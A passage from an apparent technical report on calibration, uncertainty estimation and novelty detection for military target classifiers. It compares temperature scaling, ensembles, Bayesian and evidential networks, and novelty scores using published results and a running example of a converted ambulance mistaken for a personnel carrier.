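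A likely explanation is that the texture images belong to none of the known classes, so they push the fitted temperature up and lower confidence for every input. Lower confidence improves calibration when accuracy has fallen and worsens it when accuracy has not, as in the last row of the fog table. Consistent with this explanation, Roschewitz and colleagues found that on five of the eight datasets, better calibration under shift came with worse calibration on familiar data. The developer of a target classifier therefore has to decide how much calibration on familiar data to give up for protection against a shift that may not happen.

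Changing the training involved a similar trade-off. Among networks without later recalibration, combining label smoothing with a penalty on extreme confidence gave the lowest ECE under shift on seven of the eight datasets, and on two of them ECE was half that of ordinary training. Neither technique achieved this consistently by itself, but the combination often worsened calibration on familiar data.

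Another approach adjusts the temperature for each image, depending on how far its features lie from those of known examples. This should avoid the trade-off, because the classifier would lose confidence only on unfamiliar images. It improved calibration substantially on the mammograms, but it had little effect on many other datasets and made some methods worse on the tissue samples. The texture images also stopped helping when Roschewitz and colleagues combined three networks into an ensemble. The ensemble was best calibrated under shift when they applied ordinary temperature scaling to each network before averaging.

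### Satellite images under cloud, noise and blur

Satellite images are closer to the military case than photographs or X-rays. Lehmann and colleagues checked 152 papers on pretrained models for satellite data and found that none reported a calibration measure. In their comparison of 16 encoders, described in the last section, they kept each encoder frozen and used only clear images to train a simple classification layer and fit the temperature. They then added synthetic cloud, sensor noise or motion blur to the test images at five levels of severity.

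The ECE values below are means for the eight encoders pretrained on satellite or aerial images and the seven pretrained on ordinary photographs, before any recalibration. The accuracy figures are means over all 16 encoders, including the untrained baseline.

| Condition | Accuracy | ECE, satellite-pretrained | ECE, photograph-pretrained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 0.84 | 0.03 | 0.04 |
| Cloud, grade 3 | 0.34 | 0.40 | 0.24 |
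| Cloud, grade 5 | 0.15 | 0.56 | 0.39 |
| Sensor noise, grade 3 | 0.15 | 0.69 | 0.43 |
| Sensor noise, grade 5 | 0.08 | 0.74 | 0.55 |
| Motion blur, grade 3 | 0.66 | 0.17 | 0.07 |
| Motion blur, grade 5 | 0.47 | 0.33 | 0.19 |

Nearly all the calibration errors were overconfidence. Temperature scaling made almost no difference. At cloud grade 3, it raised the average ECE from 0.400 to 0.403 for the satellite-pretrained encoders and from 0.241 to 0.251 for the others.

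Calibration on clear images was also a poor predictor of calibration under cloud. Swin-Tiny, an encoder trained on ordinary photographs, had the highest ECE on clear images, 0.064, but the lowest at cloud grade 3, 0.09. Temperature scaling raised its ECE at that grade by about 0.07. This would happen if the network had been underconfident on clear images and scaling raised its confidence on cloudy images too.

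Lehmann and colleagues looked for the source of the overconfidence by comparing each encoder's features for clean and damaged versions of the same images. On a similarity scale where 1 means the arrangement of the features is unchanged, the satellite-pretrained encoders averaged about 0.82 and the others about 0.61. If an image degrades but its features hardly change, the classification layer receives nearly the same numbers as before and its confidence stays high. The fog example uses a similar assumption.

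The evidence for this explanation is a correlation across encoders, and Panopticon is an exception. This satellite-pretrained encoder had very stable features but was the least overconfident in the analysis. Encoders pretrained on satellite images also differ in design and size from those pretrained on ordinary photographs. Networks trained on photographs often see blurred and recoloured versions during training, which may prepare them for damaged images. The comparison is a reason to test pretrained satellite encoders under bad conditions before relying on them, but it does not show that satellite pretraining causes the problem.

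Lehmann and colleagues also replaced the classification layer with a Gaussian process, a statistical model that represents a range of possible functions. This roughly halved ECE under heavy cloud but about tripled it on clear images, from 0.036 to 0.108. Roschewitz and colleagues found the same trade-off using a different method on texture images.

The tests used only synthetic cloud, noise and blur. The encoders were never retrained for the task, so a fully trained classifier might do better or worse. The classifier also assigns one category to a whole scene. A cloud that covers half a scene may leave enough to recognise it, while a cloud over a single truck hides the target completely.

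None of these three studies measured calibration on military vehicles in radar, infrared or sonar data. The arithmetic of the fog example applies to any sensor, but the ECE values under cloud do not apply to a radar that can penetrate it. The change to worry about may be an unfamiliar viewing angle for radar and a cold engine for infrared. A developer can test for this by keeping some angles or engine states out of both training and recalibration, then measuring ECE only on those.

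## Uncertainty about the model: ensembles and Bayesian approximations

Temperature scaling corrects the output of one trained network, but the same training data could have produced a different one. Training starts from random parameter values and goes through the images in random order, so two runs produce networks with different parameters, which sometimes label the same vehicle differently. Ensembles and Bayesian methods use this variation to estimate how firmly the training data support an answer.

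### Ambiguous inputs and missing training data

Aleatoric uncertainty comes from an ambiguous input. At long range, a tank and a truck may each cover three pixels of a thermal image, and no amount of extra training data would help a classifier tell them apart. Epistemic uncertainty comes from too little relevant training data. An overhead image of a tank may be clear, but a classifier trained only on ground-level views has seen no examples like it. A few hundred overhead images could remove this uncertainty.

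A confidence of 0.5 could come from an ambiguous image or from a gap in the training data, and an operator would respond differently to each. A closer look or a better sensor can resolve the ambiguity, but such a gap is a reason to distrust the classifier however good the image is.

The usual way to separate them starts from entropy, which measures how evenly probability is spread over the classes:

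$$H(p) = -\sum_{k=1}^{K} p_k \log_2 p_k$$

Entropy is 0 bits when one class has all the probability, 1 bit when two classes share it equally, and 2 bits when four do. If M networks classify the same input, with softmax values p<sub>1</sub> to p<sub>M</sub> and average p̄, the entropy of the average splits into two parts:

$$\underbrace{H(\bar p)}_{\text{total}} = \underbrace{\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} H(p_m)}_{\text{aleatoric}} + \underbrace{I}_{\text{epistemic}}$$

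The aleatoric part is the average uncertainty of the individual networks' predictions. The remainder, I, is the mutual information between the label and the network's parameters, and it measures how much the networks' predictions differ. *Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty* (2025) describes it as how much knowing the right parameters would reduce uncertainty about the label. *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026), a survey, calls the split standard for detecting novel inputs and for deciding when a classifier should decline to answer.

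Four networks each classify a target as either "tank" or "truck". In one case, two of them give "tank" a probability of 0.99 and two give it 0.01. In the other, all four give it 0.5.

| | Divided networks | Undecided networks |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of "tank" | 0.99, 0.99, 0.01, 0.01 | 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 |
| Average probability | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Entropy of the average | 1.00 bit | 1.00 bit |
| Average entropy of each network | 0.08 bits | 1.00 bit |
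| Mutual information | 0.92 bits | 0 bits |

The entropy of a 0.99 to 0.01 split is 0.99 × 0.0145 + 0.01 × 6.64 = 0.08 bits. Subtracting that from the 1 bit of entropy in the averaged prediction leaves 0.92 bits of mutual information. The average confidence is the same for both vehicles, but the mutual information is high for the first because the networks disagree, and low for the second because each network's prediction is ambiguous.

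Mutual information does not reach its maximum under complete ignorance, according to a proof cited in *An Isotropic Approach to Efficient Uncertainty Quantification with Gradient Norms* (2026). For example, a very large ensemble might spread its probabilities for "tank" evenly from 0 to 1, which is one way to represent knowing nothing. The average is still 0.5, but the mutual information is only 0.28 bits, compared with 0.92 for the divided networks. The paper uses variance in place of entropy, but in this example the variance between networks is also higher for the divided networks (0.24) than for the evenly spread ones (0.08).

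### Deep ensembles

A deep ensemble is the most direct way to obtain several plausible networks. Engineers train the same architecture several times on the same data, each time from a new random initialization. Each trained network then classifies the input separately. The program averages their softmax values, reports the class with the highest average, and computes the mutual information from the differences between the networks' predictions.

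Zamyatin, Indri and colleagues (2026), in *Is BatchEnsemble a Single Model?*, compared a deep ensemble with alternatives that use fewer computing resources. They tested on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories, on strongly distorted versions of those photographs, and on pictures of house numbers, which belong to none of the categories. They scored novelty detection by AUROC, the chance that a detector ranks a random new input as more novel than a random familiar one, so 50 percent is no better than guessing.

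| Method | Accuracy, clean | ECE, clean | ECE, distorted | AUROC, house numbers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 94.1% | 0.034 | 0.323 | 89.3% |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 93.6% | 0.021 | 0.251 | 88.4% |
| BatchEnsemble | 93.8% | 0.032 | 0.308 | 88.8% |
| Deep ensemble | 95.2% | 0.007 | 0.206 | 92.4% |

The deep ensemble was best in every column, but it still had an ECE of 0.206 on the distorted photographs. In novelty detection, with a threshold that classified 95 percent of one group correctly, the ensemble still misclassified 20 percent of the other, compared with 32 percent for the single network.

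Zamyatin and colleagues also measured disagreement between members with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a quantity closely related to mutual information. For the deep ensemble it averaged 0.037 on clean photographs, 0.176 on distorted ones and 0.277 on house numbers. Disagreement therefore rises on unfamiliar inputs, but also on bad images of familiar objects, so an operator who sees high disagreement may be looking at a new vehicle or at an ordinary truck in fog.

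Averaging tends to lower confidence because disagreement between members pulls the average towards the middle. This helps when the members are overconfident. Roschewitz and colleagues found that ensembles did better in tests under natural shifts (see the last section), but they also cite studies in which ensembles were not better calibrated than their members.

House numbers are easy to detect as novel because they look nothing like the animals and vehicles in CIFAR-10. The converted ambulance is harder because all members of an ensemble have the same design, training images and four classes, so they tend to make the same mistake of classifying it as a personnel carrier. If four members give "personnel carrier" probabilities of 0.93, 0.95, 0.90 and 0.92, and assign the rest to "tank", the average is 0.925 and the mutual information is about 0.003 bits, as low as it would be for a real personnel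 carrier.

The method assumes that plausible networks will agree about familiar inputs and disagree about unfamiliar ones, as Shen, Ryu and colleagues (2024) acknowledge in *Are Uncertainty Quantification Capabilities of Evidential Deep Learning a Mirage?* Random starting values make the networks differ somewhat, but they do not add examples of unfamiliar objects, such as ambulances, to the training data.

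### Monte Carlo dropout

Dropout switches off a random share of a network's units on each training pass so that the network does not rely too heavily on a few of them. Engineers normally turn dropout off after training. Monte Carlo dropout leaves it on and runs the same input through the network perhaps 20 times, with different units off each time. The program then treats the outputs as if they came from separate networks.

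Monte Carlo dropout needs only one training run and one stored network. But Zamyatin and colleagues explain that all its samples lie close to a single solution, while separately trained networks can reach quite different ones. In their tests, Monte Carlo dropout improved calibration but did slightly worse than a single network at detecting house numbers.

*Novelty Detection in Underwater Acoustic Environments for Maritime Surveillance* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar result for sonar. The researchers, some of whom work for the South Korean defence company LIG Nex1, trained networks on recordings of three types of ship and tested whether they could detect a fourth, leaving out each of the four types in turn. The average AUROC was 68.5 percent for Monte Carlo dropout and 70.7 percent for ordinary softmax confidence. The average for Monte Carlo dropout may be too high, since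 the paper's separate results for the four ship types lie between 54 and 60 percent. Combining dropout with ODIN, a novelty detection method that adjusts both the input and the logits, raised the average to 75.0 percent.

Kim and colleagues also measured the combined method's computing time, which grew in proportion to the number of passes. Detection improved only marginally beyond about 20 passes. With 100 passes, processing took more than twice as long as the recording, so a live system would fall steadily behind.

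*Explainable, Physics Aware, Trustworthy AI Paradigm Shift for Synthetic Aperture Radar* (2023) applies Monte Carlo dropout to ship detection in radar images. In some images, the estimated positions of large ships have relatively high uncertainty. This is useful to an operator, but it concerns the position of a known kind of object. The paper also calls the method promising for other radar uses and shows that recognition gets worse when targets appear at angles missing from the training data.

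### BatchEnsemble

BatchEnsemble tries to give the benefits of an ensemble without storing several full networks. All members share one large table of parameters, W, in each layer. Each member i also has two short lists of numbers, r<sub>i</sub> and s<sub>i</sub>, which rescale the rows and columns of the shared table:

$$W_i = W \circ r_i s_i^{\top}$$

Here r<sub>i</sub>s<sub>i</sub><sup>⊤</sup> is the table obtained by multiplying every entry of r<sub>i</sub> by every entry of s<sub>i</sub>, and ∘ multiplies the two tables entry by entry. A layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs has a million parameters. Five separate copies need five million, while five BatchEnsemble members need 1,000,000 + 5 × 2,000 = 1,010,000. The program can run all members in one pass, but it still does the arithmetic for each, so on a small processor with no spare capacity BatchEnsemble saves memory but little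 time.

The evidence is mixed on whether the members differ enough. In Zamyatin and colleagues' comparison, BatchEnsemble behaved almost like a single network, and the disagreement between its members was near zero even on house numbers. In a smaller test on handwritten digits, the members had almost identical parameters and almost never gave different labels. Zamyatin and colleagues note that the original BatchEnsemble paper reported better results with larger networks and longer training.

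Blørstad, Mostein and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Prediction Uncertainty Estimates from BatchEnsemble*, reached the opposite conclusion on tabular and time-series data, where BatchEnsemble matched deep ensembles. One test used California house prices and left the extreme values of two features out of training. On those extreme cases, the two methods made errors of about the same size, but their epistemic uncertainty, measured as a variance, was 0.386 for the deep ensemble and 0.073 for BatchEnsemble. BatchEnsemble's figure was closer to the mean squared error, which was about 0.03. A threshold that suits one type of ensemble would therefore be unsuitable for the other, even if both are equally accurate.

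### Bayesian approximations

The Bayesian approach puts the idea of many plausible networks on a formal footing. It starts with a probability distribution over the parameters w before training, P(w), and updates it with the training data D:

$$P(w \mid D) \propto P(D \mid w)\,P(w), \qquad P(y \mid x, D) \approx \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} P(y \mid x, w_t)$$

The first formula gives high probability to parameter values that explain the training data well. The second averages the predictions of T networks whose parameters w<sub>t</sub> are drawn from that distribution. Nobody can compute the distribution exactly for a network with millions of parameters, so practical methods approximate it with a simpler one, usually a Gaussian (the bell curve).

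The Laplace approximation centres a Gaussian on the parameters of an already trained network and sets its width from the curvature of the training loss. If a small change to a parameter raises the loss sharply, the data determine that parameter precisely and the Gaussian is narrow. If the loss hardly changes, many values fit the data almost equally well and the Gaussian is wide.

A full Gaussian also includes the covariance of every pair of parameters, which takes about 50 trillion numbers for a network with ten million parameters. Engineers therefore often apply the method only to the last layer. With 512 features and four classes, that layer has 2,048 parameters and the Gaussian needs about two million numbers. The earlier layers stay fixed, so if they give an ambulance the features of a personnel carrier, the last-layer approximation cannot tell the two apart. SWAG, a related method, saves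 copies of the network during training and fits a Gaussian to them.

Variational inference learns a distribution over the network's parameters during training. It stores a mean and a standard deviation for each parameter instead of a single value, which doubles the number of stored values. Training adjusts both so that networks drawn at random from the distribution fit the data while the distribution stays close to a prior chosen beforehand. To make predictions, the program draws new parameters for every pass through the network.

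Ye, Kannan and colleagues (2024), in *Uncertainty-Aware SAR ATR*, tested this on military radar images. They trained three networks with variational inference on ten vehicle types from MSTAR, then altered the test images to imitate small reflectors attached to the vehicles. Accuracy fell from 97 or 98 percent to 38 to 48 percent with one reflector, and to 8 to 17 percent with three. Using mutual information to flag altered images, they caught 66 to 86 percent of them while falsely flagging 10 percent of the unaltered ones.

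This is a direct test of epistemic uncertainty on target data, and the uncertainty clearly helped distinguish altered images from unaltered ones. The practical value of this detection depends on how common such attacks are. If 10 of 1,000 images are altered, an operator would get 99 false alarms along with seven to nine real ones. The altered vehicles still belonged to the known classes, so the test did not measure how the networks would respond to a vehicle type they had never seen.

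### Distance-aware single networks

Another family of methods uses one network and one pass, and tries to make the uncertainty grow with the distance between an input and the training examples. Distances between features are only useful if the network gives different inputs different features, but an ordinary network may map very different images to nearly the same features. Spectral normalisation, which SNGP and DDU use, limits how strongly each layer can change its input. This helps preserve distances in networks with shortcut connections around the layers.

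SNGP replaces the last layer with an approximate Gaussian process, whose uncertainty increases away from the training data. DUQ learns a centre for each class and measures how close an input's features are to the centres. DDU fits a Gaussian to the features of each class after training and checks how well an input's features fit these Gaussians.

*Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement* (Mucsányi, Kirchhof and Oh, 2024) compared 19 uncertainty methods, including these three. One test on ImageNet measured how well the methods distinguished clean photographs from mildly distorted ones. DDU did worst, with an AUROC of 67.5 percent. The Mahalanobis method, which uses distances in a similar way, did best. However, it was the only method tuned on distortions of that strength, and its advantage disappeared when the distortions were one grade stronger.

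The test covered changed conditions but no new classes, so distance-aware methods may still work for novel vehicles. But a better distance measure would not help with the ambulance if the network's features place it among the personnel carriers.

### Evidential networks

An evidential network also needs only one pass. It outputs a distribution over possible sets of class probabilities, usually a Dirichlet distribution, instead of a single set. The Dirichlet has one positive number per class, α<sub>k</sub>, which works like a count of evidence, and the probability of a class is its count divided by the total. With two classes, the counts (1, 1) and (50, 50) both give "tank" a probability of 0.5, but (1, 1) represents no evidence (mutual information 0.28 bits), while (50, 50) represents plenty of evidence that the image is ambiguous (0.007 bits).

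DAIS's *Uncertainty-Aware Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning*, which describes work by Cardiff University and the US Army Research Laboratory, proposes evidential networks for target classification so that a system can alert decision makers when its recommendations are no longer reliable. DAIS had tested the first versions only on simulated and academic data and called for suitable military datasets.

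The main objection is that training data do not contain evidence counts. Each image has a label, but nobody can say how many units of evidence it should produce, so the designer has to set the scale through the loss. In several common versions, the loss contains a weight λ that pulls the output towards (1, 1), the state of no evidence. Shen and colleagues prove that, with unlimited data and a perfect fit, such a network outputs

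$$\alpha_k(x) = 1 + \frac{1}{\lambda}\,P(k \mid x)$$

The counts depend on λ, not on the number of training examples. The table applies the formula to two vehicles, one certainly a tank and one equally likely to be a tank or a truck. With unlimited data, the clear tank should have no aleatoric uncertainty and the ambiguous vehicle should have no epistemic uncertainty.

| λ | Counts, clear tank | Aleatoric uncertainty, clear tank | Counts, ambiguous vehicle | Epistemic uncertainty, ambiguous vehicle |
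|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 11 and 1 | 0.36 bits | 6 and 6 | 0.058 bits |
| 0.01 | 101 and 1 | 0.07 bits | 51 and 51 | 0.007 bits |
| Correct value | | 0 | | 0 |

A tenfold change in one setting makes the estimated epistemic uncertainty about eight times smaller, although the vehicle and the data are unchanged. Shen and colleagues saw the same behaviour in trained networks. As they added training data, accuracy rose while the epistemic uncertainty stayed almost constant.

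Supporters can reply that the method works in practice. *Is Epistemic Uncertainty Faithfully Represented by Evidential Deep Learning Methods?* (2024), which criticizes the method, reports that many authors claim leading results for evidential networks in detecting novel inputs. Shen and colleagues accept that the networks can be useful for this, because the total evidence tends to be larger for familiar inputs than for others. They conclude that an evidential network is best understood as a novelty detector and that its output should not be read as a measurement of uncertainty. In their tests, a smaller λ always improved novelty detection.

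One proposed method is to train many ordinary networks on random subsets of the data, then train one evidential network to reproduce how much their predictions differ. It ranked at or near the top in its developers' comparisons on photographs. It suits a small onboard computer because the extra computation happens at the training centre rather than in the field. But if the original networks all confidently give an ambulance the same wrong label, the evidential network will learn to be confident in that label too.

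Rabie, Panagamuwa and Kyriakopoulos (2026), in *ELC*, tested an evidential method on radar pulses for electronic warfare, in work partly funded by the UK's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory. The last layer of their network stores example points for each class and measures how far the input's features lie from them. If the features are far from every point, the layer leaves part of its evidence unassigned. Shen and colleagues' formula does not apply directly because the design differs from the Dirichlet networks, but the designers also chose a weight in the loss, which here penalises confident mistakes.

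On synthetic pulses with noise 100 times as strong as the signal, rejecting uncertain predictions raised recall on the remaining pulses by up to 46 percent. The uncertainty score identified unreliable predictions better than a network with a Bayesian last layer, although the comparison was uneven because the Bayesian network's score was total entropy, which includes aleatoric uncertainty. Strong noise makes known pulses ambiguous, so the gain shows that the score can detect noisy signals, but not that it would detect a new type of radar.

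*Cross-Resolution SAR Target Detection Using Structural Hierarchy Adaptation and Reliable Adjacency Alignment* (2025) uses evidential learning to adapt a target detector from one radar image resolution to another, and describes this use as largely unexplored. In their review of radar target recognition, Zhou and colleagues still list uncertainty estimation as a direction for future work.

### What the methods cost on a small computer

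The figures below are invented to show the scale of the differences. They are for a network with ten million parameters, which takes up 40 megabytes and needs 20 milliseconds per image on a drone's computer.

| Method | Memory | Time per image | Training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 40 MB | 20 ms | One run |
| Deep ensemble, 5 members | 200 MB | 100 ms | Five runs |
| BatchEnsemble, 5 members | About 41 MB | 20 to 100 ms, depending on the processor | One longer run |
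| Monte Carlo dropout, 20 passes | 40 MB | 400 ms | One run |
| Laplace, last layer only | About 48 MB | Slightly over 20 ms | One run and a short fit |
| Variational, 20 passes | 80 MB | 400 ms | One longer run |
| Distance-aware network | Slightly over 40 MB | Slightly over 20 ms | One modified run |
| Evidential network | 40 MB | 20 ms | One run with a different loss |

A camera recording 25 frames per second leaves 40 milliseconds to process each frame. The deep ensemble could keep up with only every third frame, and 20 passes of Monte Carlo dropout with every tenth. A fire-control station with minutes to decide could run either. Only single-pass methods fit easily on a munition, and they have either the weakest link to real model uncertainty or a fixed set of early layers.

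### Whether the two uncertainties can be told apart

A display that marked some objects as "ambiguous" and others as "unfamiliar" would be useful only if the measures of ambiguity and unfamiliarity could vary separately. Mucsányi and colleagues found that they rarely do. They split the entropy into these two parts on ImageNet and ranked the images by each part. For all twelve methods that produce a range of predictions, the rank correlation between the two lists was at least 0.78, where 1 would mean the same order, so showing an operator both measures would mostly repeat the same information.

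Some correlation is unavoidable, because ambiguous images are also rarer in the training data. Using a different way of splitting the uncertainty, Mucsányi and colleagues estimated this part at no more than 0.45, and they attribute most of the rest to the formulas. *Position* (2025), a paper on uncertainty in language-model agents, concludes from such results that, in practice, aleatoric estimates were about as good as epistemic ones at detecting novel inputs, and epistemic estimates were about as good as aleatoric ones at predicting where human labellers disagree.

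The problem gets worse when the inputs are ambiguous. *An Isotropic Approach* cites a 2025 study in which estimates of mutual information did little better than chance once the data contained substantial aleatoric uncertainty. Long-range military sensor images are often ambiguous, so good results on clear photographs may not carry over to them.

Methods that need more computation also had little advantage at predicting which answers were wrong. In the ImageNet benchmark, most methods had an AUROC on this task within 1.4 percentage points of an ordinary network's. Evidential networks did considerably better, but their lower accuracy cancelled the gain when the score also depended on how many answers were correct.

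Mucsányi and colleagues had more success with two separate measures, the Mahalanobis distance and the uncertainty of an ordinary network. The network's uncertainty carried information about ambiguity, but the Mahalanobis distance carried almost none, and the rank correlation between the two measures was only 0.15. For a target classifier, this suggests keeping the softmax output to measure uncertainty between known classes and adding a separate score for novelty.

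## How novelty detectors score an input

A novelty detector runs alongside the classifier and gives each input a novelty score. Most scores reuse numbers the classifier has already computed, so they add little computation.

### What counts as new

Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *OpenOOD v1.5*, a comparison of about 40 detection methods, start from the list of known classes. If those classes have the numbers 1 to K and y is the true type of the object in input x, then

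$$x \text{ is novel} \iff y \notin \{1, \dots, K\}$$

The definition doesn't depend on the object's appearance or the classifier's confidence. Zhang and colleagues also call a whole collection of data novel if nearly all of its probability lies where the familiar data have almost none. They apply this to pairs of image and label, so an image of the converted ambulance with its true label counts as novel even if a personnel carrier could have produced the same pixels. The detector gets only the image, so it can detect the ambulance only if the ambulance looks different from the carriers.

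The definition also needs classes with clear boundaries. The ambulance belongs to the class "armoured personnel carrier" if engineers define that class by its hull, but it is novel if they define the class by use. The running example defines it by use, because an operator needs to know that the vehicle carries wounded people.

Several kinds of familiar input are easy to mistake for new ones.

| Input | Example | Known class? | Should a novelty detector flag it? |
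|---|---|---|---|
| Hard familiar input | A truck half hidden behind a wall | Yes | No, but its confidence should be low |
| Outlier of a known class | A tank with an improvised cage over its turret | Yes | No |
| Known object in new conditions | A truck in fog, after training in clear weather | Yes | No |
| Novel input | The converted ambulance | No | Yes |

Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) note in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that an outlier may come from a sparse part of the training distribution, so finding one does not show that the distribution has changed.

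Safety engineers may want a warning about the truck in fog as well. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) starts from the operating domain, the conditions for which the designers claim the system is safe. For a self-driving car built for Europe, a Chinese traffic sign is outside the domain, while a rare European sign is inside it, but the car's model may have had too few images to learn it. Hodge and colleagues want monitoring to cover both cases. On a target display, "unknown type" and "conditions outside the trial" call for different responses, and an operator could not tell from a single flag which response was needed.

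Open-set recognition is the task of labelling objects from known classes correctly while rejecting everything else. Zhang and colleagues regard it as essentially the same problem as out-of-distribution detection, although researchers have often developed and tested the two separately. Erlygin, Proskura and Zaytsev (2026), in *Mixed-Prior Decision Risk for Calibrated Uncertainty Estimation in Open-Set Recognition*, distinguish three errors. Accepting the ambulance, whose class is unknown, as a personnel carrier is a false acceptance, flagging a truck as unknown is a false rejection, and accepting a tank as a truck is a misidentification. Moving the novelty threshold trades false acceptances against false rejections but does little to reduce misidentifications, which come from the classifier.

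### Near and far novelty

Near novelty means new objects that resemble the known classes, and far novelty means new objects that do not. For a classifier of tanks, personnel carriers, trucks and launchers, the converted ambulance is near novelty. So is a self-propelled howitzer, which has tracks and a turret like a tank. A cow or a fishing boat is far novelty.

Zhang and colleagues build this distinction into their tests. For networks trained on the ten categories of CIFAR-10, the near group contains small photographs of other objects, such as bottles and apples, and the far group contains handwritten digits, house numbers, textures and scenes. ImageNet's 1,000 categories are so varied that they could not sort new images by meaning, so they grouped the datasets by how difficult they were for existing detectors. Detectors therefore do poorly on near novelty in the ImageNet tests partly because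 the harder datasets were placed in the near group.

### Scores from the logits

The simplest scores use only the logits a<sub>1</sub> to a<sub>K</sub>. In the formulas below, a higher score means a more novel input:

$$s_{\text{softmax}} = 1 - \max_k p_k, \qquad s_{\text{logit}} = -\max_k a_k, \qquad s_{\text{energy}} = -\log \sum_{k=1}^{K} \exp(a_k)$$

Maximum softmax probability uses low confidence as a sign of novelty. Hendrycks and Gimpel proposed it in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (2016). They warned that the softmax probability is misleading as a measure of confidence when viewed alone, and used it only to rank inputs. According to *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021), they also coined the term "out-of-distribution detection" in that paper.

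The maximum logit and the energy score keep the overall level of the logits, which softmax discards. The energy is the negative logarithm of the total that softmax divides by. For the ambulance, that total is 160.2 and its logarithm is 5.08, so the energy is −5.08. The table compares the ambulance with two familiar vehicles, using invented logits.

| Vehicle | Logits (tank, carrier, truck, launcher) | Confidence | Largest logit | Log-sum of exponentials |
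|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typical personnel carrier | 2.0, 9.0, 0.5, 1.0 | 0.999 | 9.0 | 9.00 |
| Half-hidden truck | 4.1, 4.2, 4.6, 3.2 | 0.40 | 4.6 | 5.53 |
| Converted ambulance | 2.0, 5.0, 0.5, 1.0 | 0.93 | 5.0 | 5.08 |

Low values in the last three columns suggest novelty. Softmax confidence and the largest logit both rank the truck as the most novel. The energy score ranks the ambulance as the most novel by a small margin, because the truck's several moderately high logits combine to give it a higher score. No score computed from the logits can separate the ambulance from a real personnel carrier with the same logits.

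Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, show how the scores are related:

$$\log \max_k p_k = \max_k a_k - \log \sum_{k=1}^{K} \exp(a_k)$$

For the ambulance this gives 5.000 − 5.076 = −0.076, and e to that power is 0.927, the softmax confidence. Familiar inputs tend to have both a high largest logit and a high log-sum, so subtracting one from the other removes information that could help detection. In one of Liu and colleagues' examples, a network trained on CIFAR-10 gave a familiar photograph a confidence of 1.0 and a house number 0.99, but their log-sums were 11.19 and 7.11.

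With the threshold set to accept 95 percent of familiar images, the detector wrongly accepted 51 percent of novel images using the softmax score and 33 percent using the energy score, across six sets of novel images. Average AUROC rose only slightly, from 90.9 to 91.9 percent. Adding the same number to every logit changes the energy score but not the ordinary training loss. Training therefore does not directly fix the level of the energy score, and a novel object is not guaranteed to get a low one.

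ODIN starts from the softmax score and adds two adjustments, a temperature T and a small change to the input:

$$\tilde{x} = x + \varepsilon\,\text{sign}\bigl(\nabla_x \log p_{\hat{y}}(x; T)\bigr), \qquad s_{\text{ODIN}} = 1 - \max_k p_k(\tilde{x}; T)$$

Here ŷ is the predicted label and ε is a small step size. The program calculates how each pixel affects the confidence and nudges every pixel in the direction that raises it. The method relies on the nudge raising confidence more for familiar inputs than for novel ones. The temperature is often very high. At T = 1,000, the ambulance's confidence before the nudge is 0.2507, barely above the minimum of 0.25. At this temperature, the score depends almost entirely on how far the largest logit exceeds the average logit. That gap is 2.9 for the ambulance and 0.6 for the half-hidden truck, so without the nudge ODIN also ranks the truck as more novel.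 ODIN needs extra passes through the network, and engineers have to choose T and ε.

### Distances from known examples

Other scores use the features instead of the logits. The Mahalanobis score fits a Gaussian to the features of each known class and measures the distance from the input's features z to the nearest class centre μ<sub>k</sub>:

$$s_{\text{Mahalanobis}} = \min_k \,(z - \mu_k)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (z - \mu_k)$$

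The covariance Σ describes how much the features normally vary within a class, so the same difference counts for more along a feature that varies little. Suppose there are only two features, which vary independently with standard deviations of 2 and 0.5, and the centre for personnel carriers is (10, 4). A vehicle at (14, 4) is 4 units from the centre and scores (4/2)² = 4, while one at (10, 6) is only 2 units away but scores (2/0.5)² = 16.

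A variant called relative Mahalanobis also fits one Gaussian to all the training data together and uses it to correct each distance. In *Dataset Identity, Not Novelty*, Lee and Kang (2026) propose a score called VarRatio that also uses the spread of the distances. A familiar carrier should lie close to one centre and far from the others, while an unfamiliar object may lie at similar distances from all of them. VarRatio is the logarithm of the smallest distance minus the logarithm of the variance of all the distances, and it has no setting to tune.

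The nearest-neighbour score dispenses with the Gaussian. The program stores the features of the training examples, usually scaled to length 1, and measures the distance to the k-th closest:

$$s_{\text{neighbour}} = \lVert z - z_{(k)} \rVert$$

This method suits a class whose examples form separate clusters. If head-on and side-on trucks have very different features, the centre of a Gaussian fitted to all trucks may lie between the clusters, where there are no trucks. The method has to store the training features, and 10,000 examples with 512 features each take about 20 megabytes. Zhang and colleagues also warn that stored training features make a system vulnerable to privacy attacks, which matters if an enemy can recover the munition.

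OpenMax, from the paper in which Bendale and Boult tested networks on unfamiliar photographs, replaces softmax with a version that has an extra output for "unknown". For each class, engineers average the logits of correctly classified training examples to get a centre. They then fit a Weibull distribution, a curve suited to extreme values, to the largest distances from that centre. The curve turns a new input's distance into a weight w<sub>k</sub>, which is close to 1 if the distance is ordinary and lower if it is extreme. The program then moves part of each logit to the unknown class, which has the number 0:

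$$\hat{a}_k = w_k a_k, \qquad \hat{a}_0 = \sum_{k=1}^{K} (1 - w_k)\,a_k$$

Suppose the ambulance's weight for "personnel carrier" is 0.4 and its other weights are 1. The carrier logit falls from 5.0 to 2.0, and "unknown" gets the remaining 3.0. Softmax over the five outputs then gives "unknown" 0.51 and "personnel carrier" 0.19. With a weight of 0.9, "unknown" gets 0.02 and "personnel carrier" 0.87. The result therefore depends on how unusual the ambulance's logits are compared with those of real carriers.

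### Scores that model the input itself

An autoencoder is a network that compresses an image into a short code and rebuilds the image from it. Engineers train it on familiar images only, and the reconstruction error serves as the novelty score:

$$s_{\text{reconstruction}} = \lVert x - D(E(x)) \rVert^2$$

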